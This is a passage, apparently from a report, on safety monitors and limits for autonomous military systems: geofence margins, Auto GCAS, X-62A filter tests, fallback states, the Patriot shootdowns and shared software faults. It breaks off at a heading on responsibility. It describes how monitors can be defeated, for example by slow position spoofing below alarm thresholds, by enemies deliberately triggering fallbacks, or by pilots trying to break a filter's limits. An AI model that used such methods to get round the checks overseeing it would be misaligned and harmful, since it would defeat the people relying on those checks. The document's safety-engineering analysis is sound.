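The monitor's calculation needs a precise definition of "safe" that covers more than whether the machine is obeying the rules now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but will. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule now, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules.

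Let x stand for the machine's state, here its position and speed. The designer looks for a function h such that the safe set is all the states where

h(x) ≥ 0.

For a vehicle that heads straight for a barrier at speed v, with distance d still to go and brakes that slow it at a rate a, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2a),

because v²/(2a) is the distance it needs to stop. When h is positive there is room to spare. When it is zero, the vehicle must brake now and will stop exactly at the barrier.

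The backup controller must be able to keep the machine inside this set from every state in it. Mathematicians call such a set forward invariant under the backup. A machine that starts inside the set then never leaves it. At each step, the monitor accepts the primary controller's command only if the next state is also inside, and otherwise it uses the backup, which keeps the machine inside by definition. If there is even one state in the set from which the backup cannot do this, the primary controller might bring the machine to that state, and the guarantee no longer holds.

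The safe set thus depends on the backup as well as the rule. Better brakes make the safe set larger. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so its backup might be to circle until someone intervenes or its fuel runs low. At 40 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 283 m, and a drone flying straight at the fence has to start its turn at least that far away. A steady wind would push the circle sideways, perhaps over the fence, unless the backup corrects for it.

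Engineers can work out the safe set in advance for simple machines, but the mathematics may be intractable for complicated ones. In those cases, the monitor repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre on board and checks whether it ends somewhere safe. This approach copes better with changing surroundings, but small errors in the simulation grow the further ahead it runs.

### How far from the fence must a drone brake?

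Suppose a drone flies towards a geofence at 20 m/s. Its brakes take hold half a second after its sensors measure its position, and it then slows at 4 m/s². It travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m while braking, so it needs 60 m to stop. If its measured position may be wrong by up to 5 m, the monitor has to trigger braking while the measured distance to the geofence is still at least 65 m.

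At a higher speed or with a worse position signal, the drone needs much more room:

| Situation | Delay | Braking | Position error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, normal navigation | 10 m | 50 m | 5 m | 65 m |
| 30 m/s, normal navigation | 15 m | 112.5 m | 5 m | 132.5 m |
| 20 m/s, jammed navigation | 10 m | 50 m | 50 m | 110 m |

If a designer sets a fixed margin of 65 m for a drone flying at 20 m/s and later allows it to fly at 30 m/s, the drone can end up 67.5 m outside the fence. The 50% increase in speed more than doubles the margin needed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

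Jamming is harder to deal with because the monitor may not detect it. Suppose the monitor still assumes an error of 5 m when the true error is 50 m. It brakes at a measured distance of 65 m, but the drone may be only 15 m from the fence. Since the drone needs 60 m to stop, it would stop 45 m outside the fence even though the monitor, brakes and formula all worked as designed.

The 60 m figure assumes that the drone does not speed up during the half-second delay. If the neural network is accelerating at 4 m/s² when the monitor intervenes, the drone covers 10.5 m during the delay instead of 10 m and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 60.5 m to brake, for a total of 71 m before allowing for position error. The designer can include the extra 11 m in the margin or add a separate limit that stops the drone from exceeding 20 m/s.

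The fence therefore works only while its assumptions about speed, delay, brakes, wind and position are correct. Hobbs and colleagues note more generally that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real machine deviates significantly from the model. They suggest including a range of possible disturbances in the model, so that the guarantee covers all of them. This makes the safe set smaller, and someone still has to choose the range. A designer can also have the monitor check its own assumptions, for example by comparing satellite navigation with the drone's motion sensors and widening the margin when the two differ. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) similarly recommended that people or machines be able to tell whether a deployed system is within its "envelope of competence". Deciding what the system should do outside that envelope is a separate design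 problem.

The monitor also adds parts that can fail and that an enemy can attack. Someone who sends false position signals might make the drone brake repeatedly in the middle of its area, without tampering with the neural network. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would be enough or where engineers can check the main controller thoroughly.

Limits can also conflict, as when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same moment. One experimental design handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it might pull up and cross the fence. A single system that handles both dangers together can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes more time and money to develop. If the designer has not decided which limit matters more, incidental details of the code will determine which one takes priority.

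### Which limits can a machine check?

Besides movement, designers can restrict how long a machine operates, what type of target it attacks, how many times it attacks, and when it can release a weapon. How well such a limit works depends largely on what the machine must measure to obey it.

| Limit | What the machine has to measure | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Its own position | Jamming, or wrong coordinates in the plan |
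| Time | A clock | The situation changes before time runs out |
| Number of engagements | A count of weapons released | Each drone in a swarm keeps its own count |
| Weapon release | Whether a permission is present | An officer leaves the permission on |
| Target type | What an object is | Decoys, camouflage, unfamiliar objects |
| No attacks on civilians | Who people are and what they are doing | All the failures of perception, and people the sensors cannot see |

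The first four limits need only a few numbers or a yes-or-no signal. An engineer can write the area limit as a short formula and test it across the whole map. No such formula can identify civilians, so the machine has to classify people from images and other signals, using the kind of software whose mistakes made the limit necessary.

Suppose a drone's camera software misses one person in 100. A monitor that blocks an attack whenever the same software reports a person will miss the same one in 100. Adding a second detector that also misses one in 100 would reduce the rate to one in 10,000 if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. If the second detector misses half of the people the first one misses, perhaps because they are under a net, the rate is one in 200. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program gives reason to expect some overlap of this kind. A different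 type of sensor may help more than another program using the same picture.

Designers should still build in checks for civilians, since a check that detects 99 civilians in 100 is far better than none. But they cannot guarantee that the system will follow a rule protecting civilians, as they can guarantee that it will stay inside a fence if their stated assumptions hold. They can support the rule with limits that are easier to enforce, such as letting the system operate only in an area where people have looked for civilians and found none, and having that permission expire after a short time.

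The protection from a time limit also depends on an assumption about how quickly civilians can reach the area, even though the clock is reliable. Suppose the nearest village is 3 km from a stretch of road, and an officer confirms that the road is empty and gives a drone 20 minutes to attack vehicles there. A villager on foot would need about 36 minutes to reach the road, so the limit covers that danger, but a car at 15 m/s would arrive in under three and a half minutes.

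Stumborg and colleagues ask whether an operator's choice of target expires during the mission, so that someone has to verify a new one, and whether a switch turns off the autonomous functions after a set time or outside the permitted area. They also ask whether the system can still attack a target that leaves the permitted area after someone has verified it. A designer has to answer that last question before the mission, because the system may have no radio link when the target leaves.

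A limit on the number of engagements reduces the harm in the worst case, although it does not improve the machine's judgement. In the earlier example of munitions that shared faulty map data, all 50 in a salvo went astray. If the machine could release only five before a person had to renew its permission, the same fault would send at most five astray, provided that the person noticed the problem before renewing. In a swarm, the designer has to decide whether the limit applies to each drone or to the group, because 20 drones with a limit of two each can make 40 attacks.

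For weapon release, designers can use an interlock, a device that prevents two conditions from occurring together. A lift has one that stops it from moving with its doors open. On a drone, a relay could keep the firing circuit disconnected unless the navigation unit reports a position inside the permitted area and a timer is still running. While the circuit is disconnected, the neural network's commands to fire have no effect. However, a missile with a range of 8 km could still cross the boundary if fired from a drone 200 m inside it, so the release limit must account for the weapon's range and direction as well as the drone's position.

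### A safety system with lives to its credit

In the best-documented case of runtime assurance in military service, the primary controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

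On the F-16, Auto GCAS has a single backup manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began now and compares that path with a digital terrain map. It starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, touches the terrain. Pilots already knew the manoeuvre from training, which helped them trust it.

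The developers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because the collision avoidance system could itself create hazards. A sudden pull-up during aerial refuelling could cause a collision with the tanker, and a faulty navigation unit could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. The requirements therefore prohibit an automatic recovery during refuelling or landing, or when a supporting subsystem has failed.

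False alarms also mattered. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single unnecessary pull-up. For a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because the pilot would already have pulled up. The Arizona aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so at that rate it would descend at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

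Test crews flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the system entered service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, also undated, reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots, perhaps because it is more recent. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) reports that flying into terrain accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

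These saves are strong evidence that the system can work in real emergencies, but calculating its success rate would also require counting the times an aircraft with the system hit the ground. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind is an estimate rather than a measured result. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* notes that the system also depends on satellite navigation and its terrain map. It would not pull up to avoid a mast that is missing from the map.

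This record is also hard to apply to a learned controller, because a trained pilot tries not to hit the ground and rarely needs the backup, whereas a neural network might need it on every flight. Suppose the backup works 98% of the time and its failures are independent. A pilot who needs it once in a career faces a 2% chance that it fails, while a network that needs it 50 times faces a 64% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64). Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller and cannot replace it.

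### Tests on the X-62A

The US Air Force can study learned controllers in flight more directly with the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified so that experimental software can fly it. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme, in which AI agents flew the aircraft.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a safety filter around a neural-network controller in a detailed X-62A simulation based partly on flight data. The simulated aircraft began on a course towards another aircraft and avoided a collision because the filter changed the network's commands.

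A related filter, Guardrails, has flown on the real aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the safety limits. It smoothly blended the pilot's pitch and roll commands with those of a backup controller. The results show that such a filter can run on a fighter's computers and restrain a pilot who is trying to defeat it. Fourteen successes are too few to establish a low failure rate, since a filter with a 10% chance of failing each test point would still pass all 14 about 23% of the time.

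In these flight tests, a human pilot tried to defeat the filter, although an AI can also fly the X-62A. A pilot told to attack the limits may be a harsher test than a network that rarely approaches them, but a network can send rapid or oddly timed commands that no pilot would think of. The evidence for these filters comes from flights with a human at the controls and simulations with a neural network.

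The conditions on the X-62A were also easier than those of war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that work on the aircraft does not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative enemies or missions other than air-to-air combat. The teams that prepared AI agents for the DARPA flights also had a fixed task, fixed inputs and a fixed training method. Limits are much easier to enforce when a filter receives accurate positions for both aircraft than when it has to find an enemy who is hiding or jamming its radar. The test pilot mentions planned programmes that would add several aircraft, incomplete information and operational F-16s. These would come closer to the conditions in which the assumptions behind a safe set are likely to fail.

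### Do tight limits defeat the purpose of autonomy?

Commanders want autonomous systems largely for their ability to deal with situations that nobody planned for. A critic can fairly object that every limit reduces that ability. If a drone is allowed to search only where people have already looked, for only 20 minutes, and to attack only one type of vehicle, an older guided weapon might do just as well.

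These margins can greatly reduce the area a drone can use. In a square area 1 km on each side, a drone that keeps 65 m from every edge can use about 76% of the ground. With the 110 m margin for jamming, it can use 61%. In a square 200 m on each side, the 65 m margin leaves only 12%, and the 110 m margin leaves nothing.

But those figures apply to a fixed margin, and a monitor that takes account of speed can allow a smaller margin when the drone flies slowly. At 5 m/s the drone needs 2.5 m for the delay, about 3.1 m to brake and 5 m for position error, or less than 11 m in all. By slowing down near the edges, it can use about 80% of the smaller square. A well-designed limit restricts dangerous combinations of speed and position and leaves the rest to the controller.

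Commanders can also change the limits from mission to mission. Auto GCAS has a normal setting and a minimum setting, which reduces the safety buffers so that pilots can fly very low without unwanted recoveries, but gives them less protection. Stumborg and colleagues want commanders to be able to raise or lower a system's degree of autonomy as their tolerance for risk changes. A drone that hunts submarines might be given a large area and many hours in an empty stretch of ocean, but only a narrow corridor and no permission to release weapons near a harbour.

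This answers most of the objection, but a force that accepts the limit will still lose some targets. If a target drives out of the permitted area while the radio is jammed, the drone has to let it go, even if every officer in the chain of command would have approved the attack.

Setting limits for each mission also gives planners more chances to make mistakes, often at night and in a hurry. A mistyped coordinate can move a fence over a town, and the monitor will still enforce it. Designers can reduce this danger with outer limits that no operator can widen, and with planning software that rejects any area too small for the drone to stop in.

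## What should a system do when conditions leave its design limits?

A drone will reliably stop inside its fence only while its brakes, position signal and the wind stay within the designer's assumptions. Those assumptions are part of its operating conditions, the stated range of places, weather, targets, communications and enemy action for which engineers design and test a system. Designers also have to choose a fallback state, which is what the system does when it can no longer perform its task within its limits. This state may have to last for hours, perhaps without a working radio, whereas a backup controller that brakes at a fence deals only with the next few seconds.

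UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) distinguishes a failure, in which a system does not perform as intended, from an accident, in which a failure causes unintended harm to people. A good fallback state keeps a failure from becoming an accident, but only if something triggers it in time.

### How can a machine notice that conditions have changed?

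Disagreement between sensors is one warning sign. If satellite navigation and a drone's motion sensors give positions 200 m apart, at least one of them is wrong. A third source can show which one, unless two of the three share a fault. Motion sensors drift, so the designer has to tolerate some disagreement, and an enemy can exploit that tolerance by introducing errors slowly, as with the radar that adjusted to a jammer. If the alarm sounds only when the two positions drift apart by more than 0.5 m per second, false satellite signals can push the drone sideways at 0.4 m per second without triggering it, taking the drone 240 m off course in ten minutes.

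Lost communications are easier to detect, because a timer can measure the time since the last message. But the timer cannot show the cause. A drone that has received nothing for a minute may be behind a hill, or the enemy may be jamming radios across the whole area.

Self-checks test the machine for faults, such as a motor that draws too much current. A crashed computer cannot report the crash, so engineers add a watchdog, a separate timer that the main computer has to keep resetting. If the resets stop, the watchdog starts the fallback.

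Unfamiliar inputs are the hardest to detect. The confidence score that a neural network gives with each classification is an unreliable way to detect them. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) described an early study in which networks identified images as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence, although the images looked to people like static or wavy lines.

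This is partly because many classifiers turn scores into probabilities the same way a language model does when choosing its next token, and the probabilities have to add up to 100%. If a network is trained to recognise only tanks and trucks, and a cow scores 8 as a tank and 2 as a truck, the network classifies it as a tank with 99.8% confidence. That figure compares "tank" with "truck" and doesn't measure whether the object is either one. Other detectors measure how far an image lies from the training images, but someone still has to set the distance at which an image counts as unfamiliar.

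### False alarms and missed warnings

A detector can raise an alarm in ordinary conditions or stay silent in unfamiliar ones. Suppose a drone calculates a novelty score on each flight. On ordinary flights the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On unfamiliar flights the average is 2, with the same spread. If 10 flights in 1,000 are unfamiliar, the designer's choice of alarm threshold has these results:

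| Alarm threshold | Ordinary flights interrupted (of 990) | Unfamiliar flights missed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 157 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 23 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 8.4 |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more of the flights that matter. At a threshold of 1, only about one alarm in 20 is real. With that many false alarms, crews may switch the detector off, as F-16 pilots said they would after an unnecessary pull-up.

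The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If interrupting an ordinary flight costs F and missing an unfamiliar one costs M, the expected cost in this example is lowest at a threshold of

t = 1 + ½ ln(99F/M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold should be about 3.3. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold should be about −0.16. The drone would then abandon 56% of its ordinary flights, and a commander might reasonably decide it is not worth using.

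Only a better detector or more information can reduce both mistakes at once. If the average score on unfamiliar flights were 4 instead of 2, a threshold of 2 would still interrupt 23 ordinary flights but would miss only 0.2 unfamiliar flights on average. Averaging several readings can also help if their errors are independent, but successive images of the same strange object will probably mislead the detector in the same way.

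The gap between the two curves also depends on what is unfamiliar. Thick smoke might raise the average score to 4, while a new type of truck raises it only to 0.5. With a threshold of 2, the drone would flag almost all the smoky images and miss about 93% of those showing the new truck. A detection rate measured in a laboratory therefore applies to the unfamiliar images that researchers chose for the test, and it may be much too high for something nobody thought to include.

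### Choosing a fallback state

How serious a false alarm is depends on what the machine does next, so designers have to choose the threshold and the fallback together. The table compares seven fallback states for an unarmed surveillance drone, a loitering munition and a ship's missile defence.

| Fallback | Surveillance drone | Loitering munition | Ship's missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Does not apply | Usually safe, but the target may escape | A missile may hit the ship |
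| Return | Good if navigation still works | Impossible for types that cannot land | Does not apply |
| Loiter | Gains time until fuel runs low | Gains time, but keeps an explosive overhead | Does not apply |
| Land | Avoids a crash, but the enemy may take the drone | Leaves an explosive on the ground | Does not apply |
| Self-disable | Loses the drone | Safe only if the warhead becomes harmless | Leaves the ship exposed for longer than holding fire |
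| Hand over to a person | Needs a radio link | Needs a radio link | Needs a crew with enough time |
| Continue with fewer functions | Follow a stored route without satellite navigation | Keep flying with the attack function off | Fire only at fast objects heading for the ship |

Holding fire is usually the right choice for a loitering munition, because the worst result is typically a missed target, but it may be fatal for a ship under missile attack. A missile that flies at 300 m/s and appears on radar 20 km away arrives in about 67 seconds. If the ship holds fire for 30 seconds while the crew investigates a fault, the missile comes 9 km closer. A gun with a range of only 2 km has less than seven seconds to engage the missile, which is too short for the crew to check whether the software is working.

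For the ship, continuing with fewer functions may be better. The gun could ignore distant and slow objects but still fire at anything fast that is heading straight for the ship. It might then destroy a friendly jet that flies the wrong approach. A captain under attack on the open sea might accept that risk, but in a harbour in peacetime the gun should hold fire, so the right fallback depends on the mission as well as the system.

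Crews could choose fallbacks before they leave port, in the same way that ships with the US Navy's Aegis combat system prepare for a deployment. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and writes packages of automated behaviour that the captain can activate.

Engineers call a gradual loss of functions graceful degradation. In *How do you fix a flying computer?*, Herr, Porada and colleagues (2020) want military systems to keep their essential functions under attack instead of collapsing all at once. For a surveillance drone, this could mean a sequence of fallbacks. After a minute without a link it circles, after five more it flies home, and if its battery runs low it lands in the nearest open field. Each step should need less working equipment than the one before.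 A drone that has lost its navigation cannot fly home, so if returning is the last step, the drone has no fallback for one of the most likely faults.

### When stopping is dangerous

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reported that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* put the number that idled at more than a dozen. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and military personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m.

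The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in a routine follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety and security violations and said Anduril had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted.

Anduril replied in an essay that Defense Tech Signals identifies as *How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built*. According to The Daily Upside, the company admitted that "we do fail … a lot", but said the reported failures were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests and the stories clearly came from competitors. DroneXL (2025) quotes the company as calling failures and their lessons an "essential and unavoidable part" of development. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that people in the industry were looking for ways to knock the company down.

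Anduril is right that engineers run tests partly to find failures, and that it is better for a boat to stop in an exercise than in a battle. But the number of tests does not show how often the boats idle, and by defending testing Anduril does not answer the sailors' complaint that the company had misled them. Idling may also have been sensible for each boat, since a boat that cannot interpret its orders should probably not speed off. The danger arose because many boats sat idle among other vessels and nobody could restart or move them quickly.

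Two other Navy tests that summer show what can happen next. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters report, describes a July 2025 test off California in which a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge blamed both human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. So a boat that stops needs to warn other boats away, and a crew that tows it needs a way to cut power to its engine.

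A single lost connection can also stop a whole group. A global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, halted Navy drone boats off California in August 2025, as Jeans (2026) reported in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing* reports that two dozen boats drifted for nearly an hour. In a test that April, Starlink had struggled to carry the data that several vehicles needed at once. A backup satellite link might help during an outage, but if it has less capacity, the designer also has to decide which boats may use it.

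Drifting for an hour off California does little harm, but a machine that stops near an enemy can be lost for good. In September 2026 Iran said it had captured an American underwater drone, an Anduril Dive-LD that was surveying waters near the Strait of Hormuz. A US Central Command spokesman said the drone had malfunctioned and had been "essentially dead in the water for more than a day" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*). Nothing suggests that stopping was its designed fallback, but a drone designed to stop there would have given Iran the same opportunity. The spokesman also said it carried no classified sonar or radar and had collected no sensitive data. If that is true, its capture did less harm to the United States than it might have. Herr and colleagues recommend planning for loss, and one way to do so is to leave secret equipment off a drone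 that may stop in enemy waters.

### An enemy who triggers the fallback

An enemy who knows what a machine does when something goes wrong can make that thing go wrong on purpose. Scharre calls exploiting predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking". If a drone flies home after 60 seconds without a radio link, an enemy with a jammer can end its mission in a minute and follow it back to the unit that launched it. If the drone lands instead, the enemy can collect it. If a ship's gun holds fire whenever two radars disagree, an attacker can keep it from firing at a missile by disturbing just one of them.

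The designer could let the drone continue on a stored route for ten minutes before it turns back. A short burst of jamming would then achieve little. However, if navigation has also failed, a drone flying at 20 m/s can travel 12 km in the wrong direction in that time. Sending it to a landing site away from the launch team protects the team, but someone then has to fetch it.

Designers can require two independent signs of trouble before the fallback starts. This makes the fallback harder for an enemy to trigger, but slows the machine's response to real faults that produce only one sign. Designers can also ask what an enemy would gain from triggering each fallback at will. An enemy who makes a munition hold fire saves one target, but an enemy who makes a ship's gun hold fire may be able to sink the ship, so the gun needs a fallback that still defends the ship.

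### The Patriot shootdowns

Many designs rely on a person to take over when the machine reaches its limits. The US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in both cases people were in a position to prevent the shootdown.

In the first case, in March, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and shot it down, killing the crew. The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves should have prevented the attack. A Defense Science Board task force, which Scharre quotes, found that this system "performed very poorly" and that the problem had appeared in many training exercises.

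The battery was in a mode that required a person to approve each engagement. The operator accepted the machine's identification and approved the launch. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". The operator had little time to question it, since an American anti-radiation missile of the time flew for only about four and a half minutes, and a radar crew might not see it for the whole flight. The operator also needed another way to check the identification, because a person who sees only the machine's conclusion has no good reason to approve or refuse it.

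After this accident, the Army kept Patriot batteries on standby to prevent automatic engagements. This fallback failed on 2 April. A battery displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference, possibly from radars in an unusual arrangement. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready. The battery was in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as it became ready. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators did not establish why it hit that aircraft.

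Scharre thinks the operator either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A fallback gives much less protection than it appears to if one hurried action can cancel it. A designer could reduce this danger by making the battery return from standby to a mode in which a person must approve each shot.

The two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there was about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties. The task force pointed out that the 60 batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low chance of failure per observation could lead to a shootdown. The rate per sortie matters most to a pilot, but an operator deciding whether to approve a launch needs to know how often previous launches were mistakes.

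Scharre uses the shootdowns to support the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that accidents are inevitable over a long enough time in systems that are complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to others with little time to intervene. The second shootdown fits this theory fairly well. The first is weaker evidence, because Scharre himself says that better design and training could have prevented both the identification failure and the operator's excessive trust. The Army had seen the identification system fail in exercises and could have expected it to fail again, although nobody could have predicted which aircraft would be shot down.

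### What does a person need in order to take over?

Automation can also fail by handing over abruptly to people who are not ready. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings. They had a correct warning and working controls, and the aircraft was flying normally, but they misunderstood its behaviour and put it into a stall, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre blames their confusion partly on poor displays and automation that was hard to understand.

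In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov could catch the error because he had minutes rather than seconds to decide, and because he considered how a nuclear war was likely to start, which the warning system did not.

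These cases suggest that a person can be a useful fallback only with enough time, practice in taking over, and a source of information that does not share the machine's error. UNIDIR warns that more autonomy can make this harder by increasing the operator's workload and reducing their awareness of what the machine is doing. UNIDIR concludes that human-machine teams cannot prevent accidents on their own.

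The machine also needs a safe action to take until the person responds. If an operator needs eight seconds to understand an alarm, a drone flying at 20 m/s covers 160 m in that time, so it should slow down or circle as soon as it asks for help. If nobody answers, it needs another fallback. Feldman and colleagues say that a military AI system must indicate low confidence and "cannot simply freeze", which rules out displaying "operator, take control" and doing nothing else.

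### How much damage before someone intervenes?

Scharre's main argument is that the risk of an autonomous weapon depends heavily on the damage it could do before a person can correct it. He calls this its damage potential. It grows with the power of the weapon, the time until correction, the speed of attacks, the amount of ammunition and the distance the weapon can travel. A simple formula captures part of the idea. If a weapon carries m missiles and attacks wrong targets at a rate r, and people need a time t to stop it, then

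number of wrongful attacks = the smaller of m and r × t.

Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars and imagines that they all have the same faulty targeting software. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little opportunity to find a wrong target. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it, but it can destroy only one radar. The third weapon is a hypothetical drone that needs a person's approval for every target. The fourth is a similar drone that needs no approval and can make several attacks over many hours.

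Suppose this last drone carries six missiles and attacks a wrong radar every ten minutes. If its operators can stop it after half an hour, it makes three wrongful attacks. If jamming keeps them from reaching it, it makes all six. If each permission allowed only two attacks, it would make only two, even under jamming.

The danger is greater with a fleet, because identical copies can share a fault. If 40 of these drones have the same flaw and meet the conditions that trigger it, they could make 240 wrongful attacks. Scharre gives a real example of a shared fault, though it led to no attacks. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down, so a second F-22 would have been no help as a backup for the first. The designers knew that the date line existed, but testing had not revealed how the software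 would react to it.

Scharre argues that people provide some protection against this type of failure, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. This is plausible, but people's mistakes are not fully independent either. The Patriot operators shared training and, according to the Army, a habit of trusting the machine.

A more serious objection is that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes overall, which Scharre accepts as a possibility. If 1,000 operators each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a wrongful attack on a given day, and their mistakes are independent, they make about one a day. Suppose 1,000 identical machines instead share a fault that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on a given day and makes every machine attack a wrong target. The machines average one wrongful attack every ten days, but all 1,000 attacks happen on the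 same day, about once every 27 years.

Someone who wants the fewest wrongful attacks should prefer the machines in this example, but a government that could not survive 1,000 wrongful attacks in one day, perhaps because they would start a larger war, should prefer the operators. The 27-year average is also unreliable in wartime because an enemy who discovers the fault can choose when to trigger it. Scharre's argument therefore gives a strong reason to limit how many identical autonomous weapons operate at once without supervision, though it does not show that such weapons cause more harm on average.

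### Would different software help?

If identical copies share faults, an obvious remedy is to use different programs. Feldman and colleagues recommend this for AI models, warning that there is often only one "best" model for a set of data and that relying on it everywhere creates a predictable single point of failure.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs failed together more often than chance would predict, which limits what designers can expect from this remedy. Suppose three programs vote on each decision and each is wrong on 1 input in 1,000. If their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong together on about 3 inputs in a million. If instead a tenth of each program's errors occur on difficult inputs that all three get wrong, the majority is wrong on at least 100 inputs in a million. That is more than 30 times the rate calculated by assuming independence,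 but still only about a tenth of a single program's error rate. The experiment is a good reason not to assume independence, but it does not show that diversity is useless.

Neural networks may share more errors than separately written programs do. Developers often adapt a large public model to a new task by changing only a small part of it. Feldman and colleagues warn that the adapted model would probably keep the original's weaknesses. An enemy could download the same public model and find an attack that works on several apparently different weapons. Buying from three companies gives little protection if all three started with that model or trained on the same images.

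Voting also differs from diversity across a fleet. Three programs that vote inside every drone can correct one another's errors. If each program instead runs alone on a third of the drones, no drone has a second program to correct it, but a fault in one program affects only a third of the fleet. This mix might cause more errors on average than running the best program on every drone, if the other two are worse. It still appeals to a force that wants to avoid losing the whole fleet at once.

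Using different software does not prevent failures caused by something outside the software. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators because they stood on low ground. Similarly, two dozen boats that all depended on Starlink would have lost their connection in the Starlink outage even if each ran a different program. Diversity also creates more connections that can fail. The two boats that collided in July 2025 came from different makers, and the reported causes included poor communication between onboard and outside software.

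A force can get some of the same protection more cheaply by limiting how many drones it launches at once and by installing new software on a few before the rest. It could also ground every drone when several report the same fault, but then an enemy could ground them all by faking that fault on a few.

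## Does non-determinism reduce a designer's moral responsibility?

A designer can give a drone a fence, a fallback state and a limit on its attacks, and the drone may still kill someone nobody meant to kill. If nobody could have predicted that attack, it may seem unfair to blame anyone. Philosophers have argued about this for more than twenty years, and much of their disagreement is about what a person has to foresee to be responsible.

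### The responsibility gap

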